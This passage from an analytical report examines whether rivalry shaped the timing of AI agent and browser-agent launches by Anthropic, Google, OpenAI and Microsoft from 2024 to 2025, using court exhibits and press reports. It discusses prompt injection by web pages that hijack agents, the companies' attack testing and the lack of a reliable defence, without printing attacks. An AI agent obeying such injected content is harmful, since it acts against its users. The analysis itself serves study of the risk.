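Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was not admitting that rivals had already forced it to act. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to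 implement the strictest safeguards.

Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, and they would rather Anthropic openly weaken its promise than make one it would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. But they think dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard that it can raise if rivals are careful, whereas before it started from a high standard that it could lower if they were careless.

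In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi is harsher, partly because Anthropic itself decides whether its safety argument is strong. He also points out that the appendix omits what he considers the most likely case, a close competitor with worse safeguards, and he presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead. This gap is serious because the delay model predicts the most pressure in that case. In a separate post, thezvi credits Anthropic with openness but says it broke promises that people had relied on. According to Anthropic (2026), its April 2026 revision made clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

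In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its safety framework. OpenAI later called for shared safety thresholds so that cautious developers would not suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. In the delay model, a shared threshold lowers c, because a company loses less by waiting when its rivals must wait too.

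### Whether the rules covered prompt injection

The 2026 changes came too late to explain any launch in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic released computer use a week after the second version of its policy took effect, and piloted Claude for Chrome under a lightly amended form of that version. OpenAI launched Operator under its beta framework (OpenAI, 2023), and ChatGPT agent and Atlas under the April 2025 version.

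Even the rules in force barely covered prompt injection. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an attack robbed all of ChatGPT agent's reported four million weekly users at launch, they would have to lose an average of $50,000 each for the total to reach $200 billion. The framework does track cybersecurity, but it measures a model's ability to help attack computer systems, not how easily a web page can hijack the model. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with less severe harms.

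Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also concerns models capable of catastrophic harm, which is far more severe than a stolen password or a deleted inbox. The 2026 version gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to separate policies.

The frameworks could still affect an agent's launch date. OpenAI's 2025 version requires tests for any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, and OpenAI lists Operator among the releases whose test findings it published. Those tests take time, and a rival's announcement could put pressure on the schedule. But neither framework set a maximum injection rate for release. OpenAI or Anthropic could have accepted a higher rate because of a rival without invoking its clause on competitors or telling anyone, so the absence of a public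 notice is not evidence that rivals had no influence.

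## Timing of the first three agents, October 2024 to January 2025

Anthropic launched first, then Google, then OpenAI, all within 93 days. Exhibits from the US government's antitrust case against Google show part of what Google and OpenAI were planning, and journalists learned of both companies' plans weeks before the launches. There is much less evidence about Anthropic, and it consists mostly of the reasons the company gave on launch day.

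### Anthropic, 22 October 2024

Neither Google nor OpenAI had released an agent when Anthropic launched computer use, but OpenAI's interest in the idea was publicly known. On 7 February 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was developing software that would take over a customer's device for tasks such as filling out expense reports. It described OpenAI as "hustling" to release the product while rivals like Google caught up with ChatGPT. *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks*, a Reuters article by Gomes and Sriram, repeated the story the same day, so Anthropic almost certainly knew about it.

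The story gave competitors little help with dates. McKay's *OpenAI Is Building Next-Generation AI Assistants That Can Use Your Device* said OpenAI was building two agents, one to work across the programs on a device and one for tasks on the web. *OpenAI's Next Act?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had announced no release date for either. When Anthropic launched its agent 258 days after the story, OpenAI had still announced nothing.

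Anthropic justified the timing on safety grounds. It argued that computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has. It assessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use and concluded that the model still needed only AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections. Later models might need ASL-3 or ASL-4 protections because they could contribute to a catastrophe, and computer use might increase that risk. Anthropic therefore preferred to introduce computer use with a weaker model.

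This is a reasonable argument about the order in which to do things. If computer use is coming anyway, a developer should want to meet its problems on a model that can do limited damage. But the argument sets only a deadline, the arrival of the first model that needs stronger protections. Anthropic first applied its Level 3 protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, so in October the deadline was still seven months away. Anthropic couldn't have known that then, and the uncertainty gave it some reason to act early, but the same reason would have applied in August or December.

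The argument also doesn't show that Anthropic needed to open computer use to every developer. It supports letting some outside users try the feature early. A public beta brings in more outside users, who find problems that a company's own staff miss, but Anthropic would also have learned a good deal from a trial with a few hundred developers, at less risk. Google chose a similar approach for its own agent two months later.

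Anthropic also wrote that its main worries about computer use were "present-day harms", which its safety levels do not cover. The agent's weakness probably kept the stakes low in October 2024, since few customers would have trusted it with anything valuable. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs on a real desktop, where people generally manage 70–75%. It could not yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

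Anthropic's agent failed about six tasks in seven at launch, so reliability does not explain the timing well, but recent progress might. Anthropic described a long period of trial and error, then a breakthrough after which progress came quickly. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised how fast the skill carried over to other software. Claude's score on OSWorld was nearly double the 7.7% of the next-best model of its kind. A laboratory that has just got a feature working, and is about to release a new version of its main model, may well include the feature without thinking much about competitors.

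The timing of the launch, two weeks before the US elections of 5 November, is very slight evidence that Anthropic was in a hurry. Anthropic wrote that it was "on high alert" for attempts to misuse Claude in ways that could undermine trust in the elections. It monitored requests related to the election and steered Claude away from creating social media posts and using government websites. Waiting fifteen days would have removed most of this worry, so Anthropic must have thought either that the risk was small or that waiting had significant drawbacks. It gave the first explanation, writing that computer use was not capable enough to add much to existing risks, which is plausible for such an unreliable agent.

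### Whether Anthropic was trying to get in first

Since no rival had launched, the competitive explanation to consider is that Anthropic wanted to launch first. Some circumstances fit this explanation. Anthropic knew that a larger company was working on the same kind of product, and it released its own while the product was still slow and unreliable.

To pre-empt a rival's launch, a company needs to know its date. OpenAI was suspected of doing this with GPT-4o, when it knew the date of Google's conference. Anthropic had no such date for OpenAI's agent, at least from public sources, and Google's plan for a December preview became public four days after Anthropic's launch. Anthropic may have heard of Google's plan privately, since people in the industry talk and change jobs, but no evidence of that has emerged.

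A more general form of pre-emption is harder to rule out, because in the delay-cost model a company that wants to be first has a reason to launch early even if it doesn't know any rival's schedule. This reasoning and the ASL-2 argument both predict an early release of an unfinished product, and Anthropic could have believed both. Only records of its internal discussions from the summer of 2024 would show how much each mattered. The antitrust case produced such documents from Google and OpenAI, but nothing similar on Anthropic's computer-use plans.

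### Google, 11 December 2024

Google was already working on browser agents 117 days before Anthropic released computer use. In *Quick perspective on Chrome+Agents* (Tabriz, 2024), an email of 27 June to Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and three colleagues, Parisa Tabriz, who ran Chrome, described prototypes that her team was building with DeepMind and other groups at Google. She wanted agents to take over repetitive work across websites and fill in long forms. She also mentioned many "non-trivial" research and product challenges in bringing agents to Chrome at scale, but the details are blacked out in the public copy.

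The best evidence about the date is Google's *DH Daily Briefing* (2024), Hassabis's schedule for 19 September. It lists a review of Chrome and "UI Actions" with two agenda items, "Jarvis current capabilities" and "December 9 & beyond". So Google's leadership was discussing Jarvis, which became Project Mariner, alongside a December date 33 days before Anthropic announced its agent.

It is unclear from the agenda what was due on 9 December. A public preview seems most likely, because Google unveiled Mariner on 11 December, but it could have been an internal deadline or an event at which Jarvis was only one item. If it was the preview, Google was two days late. A company that had sped up to answer Anthropic would more likely have released it ahead of the old schedule.

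A Chrome presentation that Google prepared for the same day suggests the same thing. It lists "multiple AI prototypes" for 2024 and, for the company's I/O conference in 2025, an assistant in desktop Chrome built on Gemini Live, Google's conversational AI. Showing Mariner to selected testers in December and keeping the finished product for later fits that sequence well.

On Saturday 26 October, soon after Anthropic's launch, The Information reported that Google was developing an AI that would take over a web browser to do research, buy products or book flights. The site spoke to three people with direct knowledge of the product, two of whom said Google planned to preview it as early as December, alongside its next flagship Gemini model. The plans were tentative, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Preview AI That Takes Over PCs, Information Says* (2024), and Google declined to comment on "speculation".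 SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing new AI that can automate web browsing tasks* (2024) identified the model as Gemini 2.0 and relayed that the agent, called Jarvis, worked only in Chrome and took a few seconds between actions.

Even without the court exhibits, this report would be good evidence that the plan was older than Anthropic's launch. A company could hardly build an agent in four days, let alone one that several people know well enough to describe its speed. The link to Gemini 2.0 also suggests an older plan, because a flagship model takes months to train and has its own release schedule, and an agent that depends on it will usually come out when the model does. Notes from another of Hassabis's meetings on 19 September list "flash v2", apparently the smaller Gemini 2.0 model, as on track for early October. It is unclear whether that meant the end of training or a release,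 but the model was clearly well advanced.

Anthropic's launch may explain why the story appeared when it did. The sources told The Information that Jarvis was similar to the product Anthropic had announced that week. Perhaps they did not want Google to look behind, or perhaps the reporter started asking around after Anthropic's news. In either case, Anthropic's announcement would have affected the publicity around Google's agent six weeks before anyone could try it, but not the agent's launch.

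Android Authority's *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you* (2024) reported on 6 November that Google had accidentally published an internal preview of Jarvis in the Chrome Web Store. The listing called it "a helpful companion that surfs the web with you". People could download it for a short time, but according to Engadget's *Google accidentally leaked a preview of its Jarvis AI*, a reporter who tried it found that access permissions stopped it from doing anything.

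The leak shows that Google had packaged the agent as a Chrome extension at least 35 days before the launch. That alone is weak evidence about whether Anthropic influenced Google, because a team with a working agent could probably build an extension for it within the fifteen days after Anthropic's announcement. But the leak makes a last-minute change of product unlikely. In December, Google previewed the product its staff had described in October, in the same browser and with the same model family.

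Doubts about the agent's readiness could explain why Google gave access only to testers it had chosen when it released the agent in December. Tabriz had listed unsolved problems in June, and the agent was slow in October. But nothing suggests that the agent became ready for those testers only in the second week of December, so the arrival of Gemini 2.0 better explains the date.

### OpenAI, 23 January 2025

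OpenAI launched last, although it had been working on agents for longer than the public record shows either rival working on its project. The intervals before Operator's release help show when another company could have influenced it.

| Date | Event | Days before Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Feb 2024 | First report of OpenAI's agents | 351 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic launches computer use | 93 |
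| 26 Oct 2024 | Report of Google's December plan | 89 |
| 13 Nov 2024 | OpenAI tells staff it will launch in January | 71 |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Date of OpenAI's strategy document | 52 |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Google unveils Project Mariner | 43 |
| 7 Jan 2025 | Report that prompt injection caused a delay | 16 |

OpenAI did not decide to build an agent because Anthropic had one, since OpenAI's project was already under way eight months before Anthropic's release. Google's progress may have been a factor, if The Information was right about why OpenAI was hurrying, but that was progress on Gemini as a chatbot. By late October the project also had a name. Reuters' *Google to develop AI that takes over computers, The Information reports* (2024) mentioned that OpenAI wanted its models to browse the web with the help of a "CUA", short for computer-using agent, which is what OpenAI called the model behind Operator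 in January.

On 13 November, OpenAI's leaders told staff at a meeting that they would release Operator in January, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024). Bloomberg correctly reported the month and the label "research preview" more than two months before the launch. One of its sources said that OpenAI had several agent projects and that the nearest to completion was a general-purpose tool that worked in a web browser.

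If Anthropic's launch changed OpenAI's planned release month, it most likely did so in the 22 days before that meeting, which is long enough for executives to rearrange a schedule. It's also quite possible that they had settled on January in the summer and only told the wider staff in November. Bloomberg described the plan as part of an industry-wide push that included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and added that OpenAI and its competitors were seeing diminishing returns from their efforts to build more advanced models. Neither Bloomberg nor its sources said that Anthropic had affected the date.

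OpenAI knew from press reports in October that Google might preview an agent in December, but it still planned to release its own in January, so it either was not trying to release its agent before Google or could not. OpenAI kept to its January plan after Google unveiled Mariner.

The order of OpenAI's releases is also weak evidence that it was not responding directly to Anthropic. Bloomberg's source said that OpenAI planned to offer the agent both as a research preview and to developers through an API, the form in which Anthropic sold computer use. The consumer product arrived on time, and the developers' version came 47 days later. A company chiefly worried about losing developers to Anthropic would probably have released the developers' version first. But OpenAI's main business was ChatGPT, so it could still have been responding to Anthropic in the market where it was strongest.

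### "The timing is right"

The antitrust case also made public a heavily redacted OpenAI strategy paper. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) lists it among the exhibits from the remedies hearing as RDX0355, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* quotes its explanation of why OpenAI would start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" in the first half of 2025. OpenAI wrote that the "timing is right" because models like o2 and o3 were "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks" and tools such as computer use could help ChatGPT take action.

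This is an internal explanation based on readiness, so it deserves more weight than a launch announcement. It also fits a common cause, since better reasoning models were becoming available across the industry. But it is weaker evidence about Operator than it first seems, because the paper covers half a year of work on ChatGPT. It also came 19 days after the staff meeting, so it can't be the document in which OpenAI chose January.

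The model Operator launched on also fits poorly with the paper's explanation. OpenAI's reason for optimism was o3, but it launched Operator on a model built from the older GPT-4o and did not move it to o3 until 120 days later. If OpenAI had timed the agent by the arrival of a sufficiently capable model, as the paper implies, it might have waited until spring. OpenAI did train the GPT-4o-based model further in reasoning, and the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, far above Anthropic's October score, so launching in January was hardly reckless. Still, the paper explains why 2025 looked like the year for agents better than it explains why OpenAI released Operator in January.

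In the same paper, OpenAI named Claude, Gemini and Copilot among its near-term rivals and wrote that its culture "values speed, bold moves, and self-disruption", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*. It singled out one company, whose name is redacted in the court copy, as the biggest threat for 2025 because that company could build an equivalent assistant into all its products. Tom's Guide guessed Meta and The Decoder guessed xAI, the maker of Grok. Anthropic is an unlikely candidate because it had no comparable range of products. The two outlets quote no passage that links a date to a rival's agent, but so much of the paper is redacted that this absence is weak evidence. The legible text shows that OpenAI felt a general pressure to move fast, which it would have felt even without Anthropic's launch.

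### The reported delay over prompt injection

In early January 2025, The Information reported that prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent and that OpenAI could launch it that month. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* summarises the report.

It's unclear what the delay was measured against. OpenAI had never published a date, and in November it told its staff to expect a launch in January, which is when Operator appeared. If OpenAI did postpone the launch, it must have done so before the November meeting or within January. "Delay" may instead have meant only that OpenAI had started early and was still behind Anthropic and Microsoft, which is roughly how Landymore presents it.

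On the first reading, the report is fairly strong evidence against a hurried response, because OpenAI would have been holding back an agent for safety reasons when Anthropic launched its own, and would have continued to do so for another three months. On the second reading, it is evidence only that OpenAI's staff considered prompt injection a serious problem. It is also possible that OpenAI was running late and the report's sources there preferred to attribute the delay to caution.

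OpenAI, too, launched its agent without having solved the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) noted in an update of 7 January that no reliable defence existed, and OpenAI released Operator 16 days later. In the meantime, OpenAI could add protections that limited the damage, such as asking the user before important steps. Operator can only have been ready in the sense that OpenAI now considered the remaining risk acceptable, and a competitor's product on the market could have influenced that judgement without anyone recording it.

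On launch day, OpenAI published a system card describing outside testing and an evaluation under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated the agent medium risk for persuasion and low risk for cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework allowed release at medium or below. These ratings did not cover prompt injection, so they do little to explain the launch date.

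### Zaremba's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude to releasing its agent surprised some OpenAI employees, Landymore writes, again citing The Information's report. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba publicly criticised Anthropic for releasing the agent without proper safeguards, The Decoder reports, and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same. The Decoder quotes only those three words, so the scope of his original criticism is unclear.

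Zaremba's charge is partly fair to Anthropic's launch. Anthropic reported, in a model card passage that Willison reproduces, that it had built test sets of prompt injections and trained the model on them. But it left the other precautions to developers, including restricting internet access to the sites a task required and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks. Zaremba was also talking about a competitor that had released its agent before OpenAI, at a time when people were asking why OpenAI was late.

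The remark is more useful as evidence about OpenAI's own calculation. It shows that a senior figure there had studied Anthropic's launch and thought the public would judge OpenAI more harshly for the same product. OpenAI expected an incident to harm it more than it would harm Anthropic, so the delay-cost model predicts that it would test for longer. This would explain why OpenAI began first but finished last, even if its engineers were no slower. Anthropic's launch also gave OpenAI an example to improve on, and may have strengthened the case for Operator's protections even if it did not change the release date.

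### Other announcements that week

Other assistants appeared at almost the same time as Operator. On 22 January, Google announced that Gemini on phones could carry out a task across several apps from one prompt, and a day later Perplexity released a similar assistant for Android, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases Operator agent as rivals enhance their AI services* (2025) also mentions Anthropic's Citations feature, released on 23 January, and describes the rivals' updates as coming "in conjunction" with OpenAI's.

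OpenAI can't have launched Operator in reaction to Google's news of the day before. Platformer mentions that an outside tester, Dan Shipper, had already been using Operator for a few days, so the launch was under way by then. Google had its own reason to announce on 22 January, the date Samsung had chosen to present its new Galaxy phones with Gemini.

It is more plausible that a smaller company timed its release around OpenAI's. Anyone who followed the news had known since November to expect Operator in January. On the 21st, Gülen (2025), in *Leaked*, reported that a software engineer known for accurate leaks claimed to have found traces of it. Perplexity might have wanted news coverage on the same day as Operator, but two days is very little time to prepare a release, so it would have needed to have the product ready already.

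The only evidence that Anthropic timed Citations to draw attention away from Operator is that both launched on the same day, and such coincidences are common. Even if Anthropic did choose the date for that reason, it would show that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI in January, but would not explain why OpenAI launched Operator when it did.

### How likely a response was in each case

The probabilities that follow are rough judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move them by a factor of two.

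Anthropic most likely launched in October because computer use had started to work and a new version of Claude was ready to include it. No rival had a product for Anthropic to respond to, and the chance that it picked the month to get ahead of a particular launch it knew about is perhaps one in ten. A general wish to be first is much more likely to have played some part, maybe as likely as not, and Anthropic could have had that wish while sincerely believing the ASL-2 argument.

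The chance that Anthropic's launch moved Google's preview into December is below one in twenty. For that to have happened, the September briefing would have to refer to something unrelated, and the sources of 26 October would have to have described a plan only days old. Anthropic might still have affected the exact day or some of the wording, but there is no sign of either. This is the clearest of the three cases because a court published Google's papers.

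OpenAI's timing is the hardest to judge. There is about a one-in-four chance that Anthropic's launch moved Operator's date by a week or more, in either direction. Executives who saw a rival in the market could have pressed for January instead of March, or they could equally have seen Anthropic's sparse list of precautions and allowed more time for their own. If an OpenAI schedule from before 22 October already had Operator in January, the probability would fall close to zero. If it had a date in the spring, Anthropic's launch would become the leading explanation for the change.

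## Timing of the 2025 launches, from ChatGPT agent to Atlas

The timing of OpenAI's release of its computer-use model to developers on 11 March 2025 is easy to explain, because someone inside the company had described the plan to Bloomberg the previous November. The timing of the launches from July onwards is harder to explain, because so many companies were working on browser agents by then that almost any date fell soon after another company's news. The internal documents shown as exhibits in Google's antitrust case don't cover these launches, because the hearing was in the spring of 2025. The remaining evidence is mostly launch posts, leaks to reporters and one long interview with the team that built ChatGPT agent.

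### ChatGPT agent, 17 July

Perplexity, the AI search company, launched its Comet browser on 9 July, eight days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. PPC Land reported that Comet went first to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list. Its assistant could send an email or buy a product for the user, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. This made it a direct competitor to ChatGPT agent.

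However, OpenAI had published the idea behind ChatGPT agent 157 days before Comet went on sale. At the end of *Introducing deep research* (2025), dated 2 February, the company said it planned to combine its research tool with Operator in ChatGPT, so that one product could both investigate online and take action.

In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, three members of the team explained how the merger came about. Casey Chu, who had worked on Operator, said the idea came up while the team was planning its roadmap. Operator could click through a page but was poor at reading long articles, and deep research had the opposite weakness. A colleague had also analysed what people typed into Operator and found that many requests combined both kinds of task, such as researching a trip and then booking it.

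Staff promoting a new product would probably leave out a competitor even if it had mattered. Some details they gave for other reasons are more useful. The two teams had been working together for a few months. They trained the model on a huge number of virtual machines, all visiting the internet at once, and the training sometimes failed. They then spent "many weeks" checking that nobody could use the agent to help make biological weapons. The model must have existed before 9 July, since it had been through many weeks of testing by 17 July.

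The biological tests also limited how early OpenAI could launch the agent. OpenAI chose to treat it as having High biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. That decision activated extra safeguards, including always-on monitors. Even if Comet had alarmed an OpenAI executive enough to seek an earlier launch, those safeguards would have had to be working first.

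Isa Fulford, from the deep research side, said in the interview that the team had framed the training run as a "minimum shippable de-risk" and called the result the most basic version the two teams could make together. She added that the label was mostly for internal public relations. It could suggest that the team wanted to release something soon, but they must have settled on it before or during training, so Comet's July launch can't have been the reason.

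The remaining possibility is that OpenAI had a finished agent and released it a few days early. The rollout is weak evidence for this. OpenAI had made Plus subscribers wait 23 days after Pro subscribers for deep research, but promised them ChatGPT agent within days. It may have wanted to reach more people quickly, or it may have had more computing capacity by July. The chance that Comet's launch moved the date by a week or more is about one in twenty. A shift of a day or two is more likely, though there is no evidence of one.

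### Claude for Chrome, 26 August

Anthropic launched its Chrome extension 48 days after Comet and 40 days after ChatGPT agent. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not published a plan that would show when it began work on such a product.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for building the extension. It had spent the previous few months connecting Claude to calendars, documents and other software, and it saw working directly in the browser as the "next logical step". It also considered AI that uses a browser "inevitable", because so much work happens there. These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted a browser agent, but not why it released one in August.

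Anthropic's reason for releasing a pilot was that internal testing can't reproduce the variety of real browsing or the new attacks that people keep inventing. That is a reason to give some outsiders access before the company considers the product safe, but it doesn't explain the release date, because Anthropic could have acted on it as soon as the extension worked.

Anthropic mentioned that other browser agents were emerging but did not name them. Reporters did; for example, eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* compared the extension with Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

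Of all the launches in this period, this is the one where a rival is most likely to have prompted the product as well as its date. Anthropic already had a model that could operate a screen, so a small team could perhaps have built an extension around it in a few weeks. But Anthropic's staff also used early versions to manage calendars, file expense reports and test website features. The company ran 123 attack tests covering 29 scenarios, added defences and then measured the improvement. All of this could have been done in the 48 days after Comet came out, but the schedule would have been tight, and it seems more likely that the project began earlier.

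Anthropic could still have used a small pilot to enter the market early, which is a reasonable response to rivals in the delay-cost model. Three weeks later, it widened access tenfold. It had promised to expand as its safety measures improved, but Anthropic (2025) lists new features for that September release, including longer workflows and saved shortcuts. This may mean the pilot had gone well, or that Anthropic felt some pressure to grow. There is about a one-in-five chance that a particular rival product moved the pilot's August launch by a week or more.

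### Gemini in Chrome, 18 September

A court ruling may better explain the timing of Google's September announcement than any rival's product. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an unlawful monopoly in online search, and the US Department of Justice then asked for the sale of Chrome. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) dates the remedies decision to 2 September 2025. Mehta refused to order a sale but restricted Google's contracts. Sixteen days later, Google began adding Gemini to Chrome for US users.

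Google had an obvious reason to wait, since building its AI assistant deeply into a browser it might soon have to sell would have been awkward, both as an investment and in front of the judge. The opinion, whose text appears in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust Fall 2025*, also names Gemini. It bars Google from paying a partner to place one product, such as Chrome, on the condition that the partner also places another, such as the Gemini app. These limits cover deals with companies that distribute Google's products, so after the opinion Google could be fairly confident about adding Gemini to its own browser.

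But Google had announced its plans in May, while the government was still asking the court to make it sell Chrome. 9to5Google reported that month that Gemini was coming to Chrome on desktop computers, first to answer questions about the current page and "later this year" to navigate websites. The September rollout may therefore have been the next step on an existing schedule. Bloomberg Law's *Google Adds Gemini to Chrome After Dodging Forced Sale* (2025) covers the ruling and the rollout together, but this shows only that the rollout came after the ruling.

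The Star's *Google adds Gemini to Chrome browser after avoiding antitrust breakup* (2025), a Reuters story, also described the integration as a push to compete with agentic browsers such as Comet. Perplexity, Comet's maker, had made an unsolicited $34.5 billion offer for Chrome in August. Google had competitive reasons to improve its browser, but it had announced the main features seven weeks before Comet went on sale.

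The product's agent features are more informative because Google kept delaying them. In May, Google planned to release them that year, and in September it planned to do so in "the coming months". It released them in early 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had both launched agents in their own browsers. Any pressure from rivals was not enough to make Google meet its original date. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the ruling moved the September announcement by a week or more, compared with one in ten for any rival's product.

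### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 7 October

Google released its computer-use model for developers one day after OpenAI's developer conference. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model can navigate the web* (2025) mentioned the two events together and called Google "somewhat late to the party".

Google was late by its own deadline. In a May keynote, Google (2025) said that Project Mariner's computer-use abilities would be available to developers more broadly "this summer", and that trusted testers were already building with them. It repeated the promise in *Gemini API I/O updates*, a post for developers, and in *100 things we announced at I/O*, which named six companies trying the tool. Summer ended on 22 September at the latest, so Google missed its deadline by at least 15 days.

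This is strong evidence against a one-day reaction. A company that has already missed a public deadline usually releases the product once it is ready, regardless of other news. If the company could have sped up the release to answer a rival, it would have had better occasions in July and August, when Comet, ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome appeared and its own deadline had not yet passed.

The launch post supports this view. In it, Google DeepMind said it had mentioned the developer release earlier in the year, though it left out the word "summer". Its own teams were already using the model in production to test software interfaces, and outside developers in an early-access programme had built assistants and automated workflows with it, so this work must have begun some time before the launch.

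The two announcements differed more than the coverage suggested. According to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), the main change in OpenAI's was that users could call up apps such as Spotify and Zillow by name inside a chat, though SiliconANGLE described the news as an improvement to ChatGPT agent. Such apps rely on connections to ChatGPT that their owners have built, whereas a computer-use model is most valuable where no such connection exists.

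Google might have held a finished model for a few days to share in the attention around OpenAI's conference, or to avoid launching on the same day. The chance that the conference moved the launch by a week or more is about one in fifty. The chance that rivals' actions in general moved it that much is perhaps one in ten, mostly because months of competing launches could have affected how Google assigned its engineers.

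### Atlas, 21 October

OpenAI was considering a browser at least eleven months before it released one. On 21 November 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI considers taking on Google with browser, the Information reports* (2024) relayed The Information's report that the company had recently thought about building a browser to go with ChatGPT. According to parts of the original story quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2024), OpenAI had hired Ben Goodger, a founding member of Google's Chrome team, and Darin Fisher, who had worked with him on Chrome, but several people said the company wasn't "remotely close" to a launch.

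In April 2025 an OpenAI executive testified in the antitrust case that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced a sale. Cai, Hu and Tong (2025), in *Exclusive-OpenAI to release web browser in challenge to Google Chrome*, reported on 9 July that OpenAI would launch its own browser "in the coming weeks". Their sources said the browser used Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, and would let agents such as Operator carry out tasks for the user. One source said OpenAI had decided against a plug-in for another company's browser because it wanted more control over the data it could collect.

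Reuters published the story on the day Comet launched. Perhaps someone at OpenAI wanted to take some attention from Perplexity, or perhaps Reuters hurried a story it already had. Either would be a publicity response to Comet, like the October 2024 leak about Google's agent. But three people said Atlas was already close to release, so Comet's launch would not be the reason OpenAI built it.

The sources were right about the agent and apparently about Chromium, since Willison (2025) found that Atlas identified itself to websites exactly as Chrome does. They were badly wrong about the date, predicting a launch in "weeks" when Atlas arrived 104 days later. It is unclear whether they were too optimistic or OpenAI postponed the launch, but either possibility weakens the case that OpenAI was racing Comet. If OpenAI had been in a hurry, it would have tried to launch in August, because Comet was already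 on sale and Atlas was reportedly almost finished.

Two events in the autumn could have restored some urgency. On 2 October, 19 days before Atlas launched, Perplexity made Comet free to everyone. It said millions of people had joined the waiting list, according to PPC Land. Microsoft was also about to hold an event featuring its own browser agent. OpenAI launched Atlas only for Mac computers, said versions for Windows and phones were "coming soon", and described the agent mode as an early experience that might make mistakes on complex tasks (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). A company that felt no pressure might have waited until its browser was ready for more devices, although software companies often start with one.

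Atlas also came out during a busy period for OpenAI. Axios placed it in a run of launches that included a personalised dashboard called Pulse, the Sora video app, apps inside ChatGPT and a way to buy goods without leaving the chat.

Rivalry with Google clearly influenced the decision to build Atlas. Chrome had more than three billion users, and a browser would give OpenAI direct access to the kind of data on web activity that had long helped Google sell advertising. But Chrome had existed for years, so this rivalry doesn't tie Atlas to any particular announcement. Mehta's refusal to order the sale of Chrome meant that OpenAI could not buy it instead of building a browser, but OpenAI had started building its own months before he ruled.

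There is about a one in five chance that Comet's free release or Microsoft's upcoming event moved Atlas's launch by a week or more. This is the least certain of the 2025 judgements. The estimate would rise sharply if a plan from September showed a November launch on Mac and Windows together.

### Microsoft's release two days later

On 23 October, Microsoft added an agent to Copilot Mode, a set of AI features in its Edge browser. The agent could book restaurants and unsubscribe from mailing lists, and another new feature grouped past browsing by topic. McKay reports in *Microsoft Launches Near-Identical Browser Days After OpenAI's Atlas* that both features were in a limited preview in the United States, and calls the timing "hard to ignore".

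*Two days after OpenAI's Atlas, Microsoft relaunches a nearly identical AI browser*, a TechCrunch article reposted by Business Ghana, reports that Microsoft had launched Copilot Mode with more basic features in July and had scheduled the October release weeks in advance. If either company was reacting to the other, it was therefore more likely OpenAI, which could have moved Atlas forward to launch before an event it knew about, though nobody has reported that it did.

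The pattern recurs across the year. The table below lists each launch with a rival's event that might have prompted it and an earlier public sign that the company was already working on the product.

| Launch | Possible prompt | Days from prompt to launch | Earlier sign of the project | Days from sign to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Comet goes on sale | 8 | Plan to merge the two tools, 2 Feb 2025 | 165 |
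| Claude for Chrome | ChatGPT agent | 40 | None with a date | Unknown |
| Gemini in Chrome | Comet goes on sale | 71 | Google's conference, 20 May 2025 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenAI's conference | 1 | Google's conference, 20 May 2025 | 140 |
| Atlas | Comet becomes free | 19 | Report of a possible browser, 21 Nov 2024 | 334 |
| Agent in Edge | Atlas | 2 | Copilot Mode, July 2025 | About 90 |

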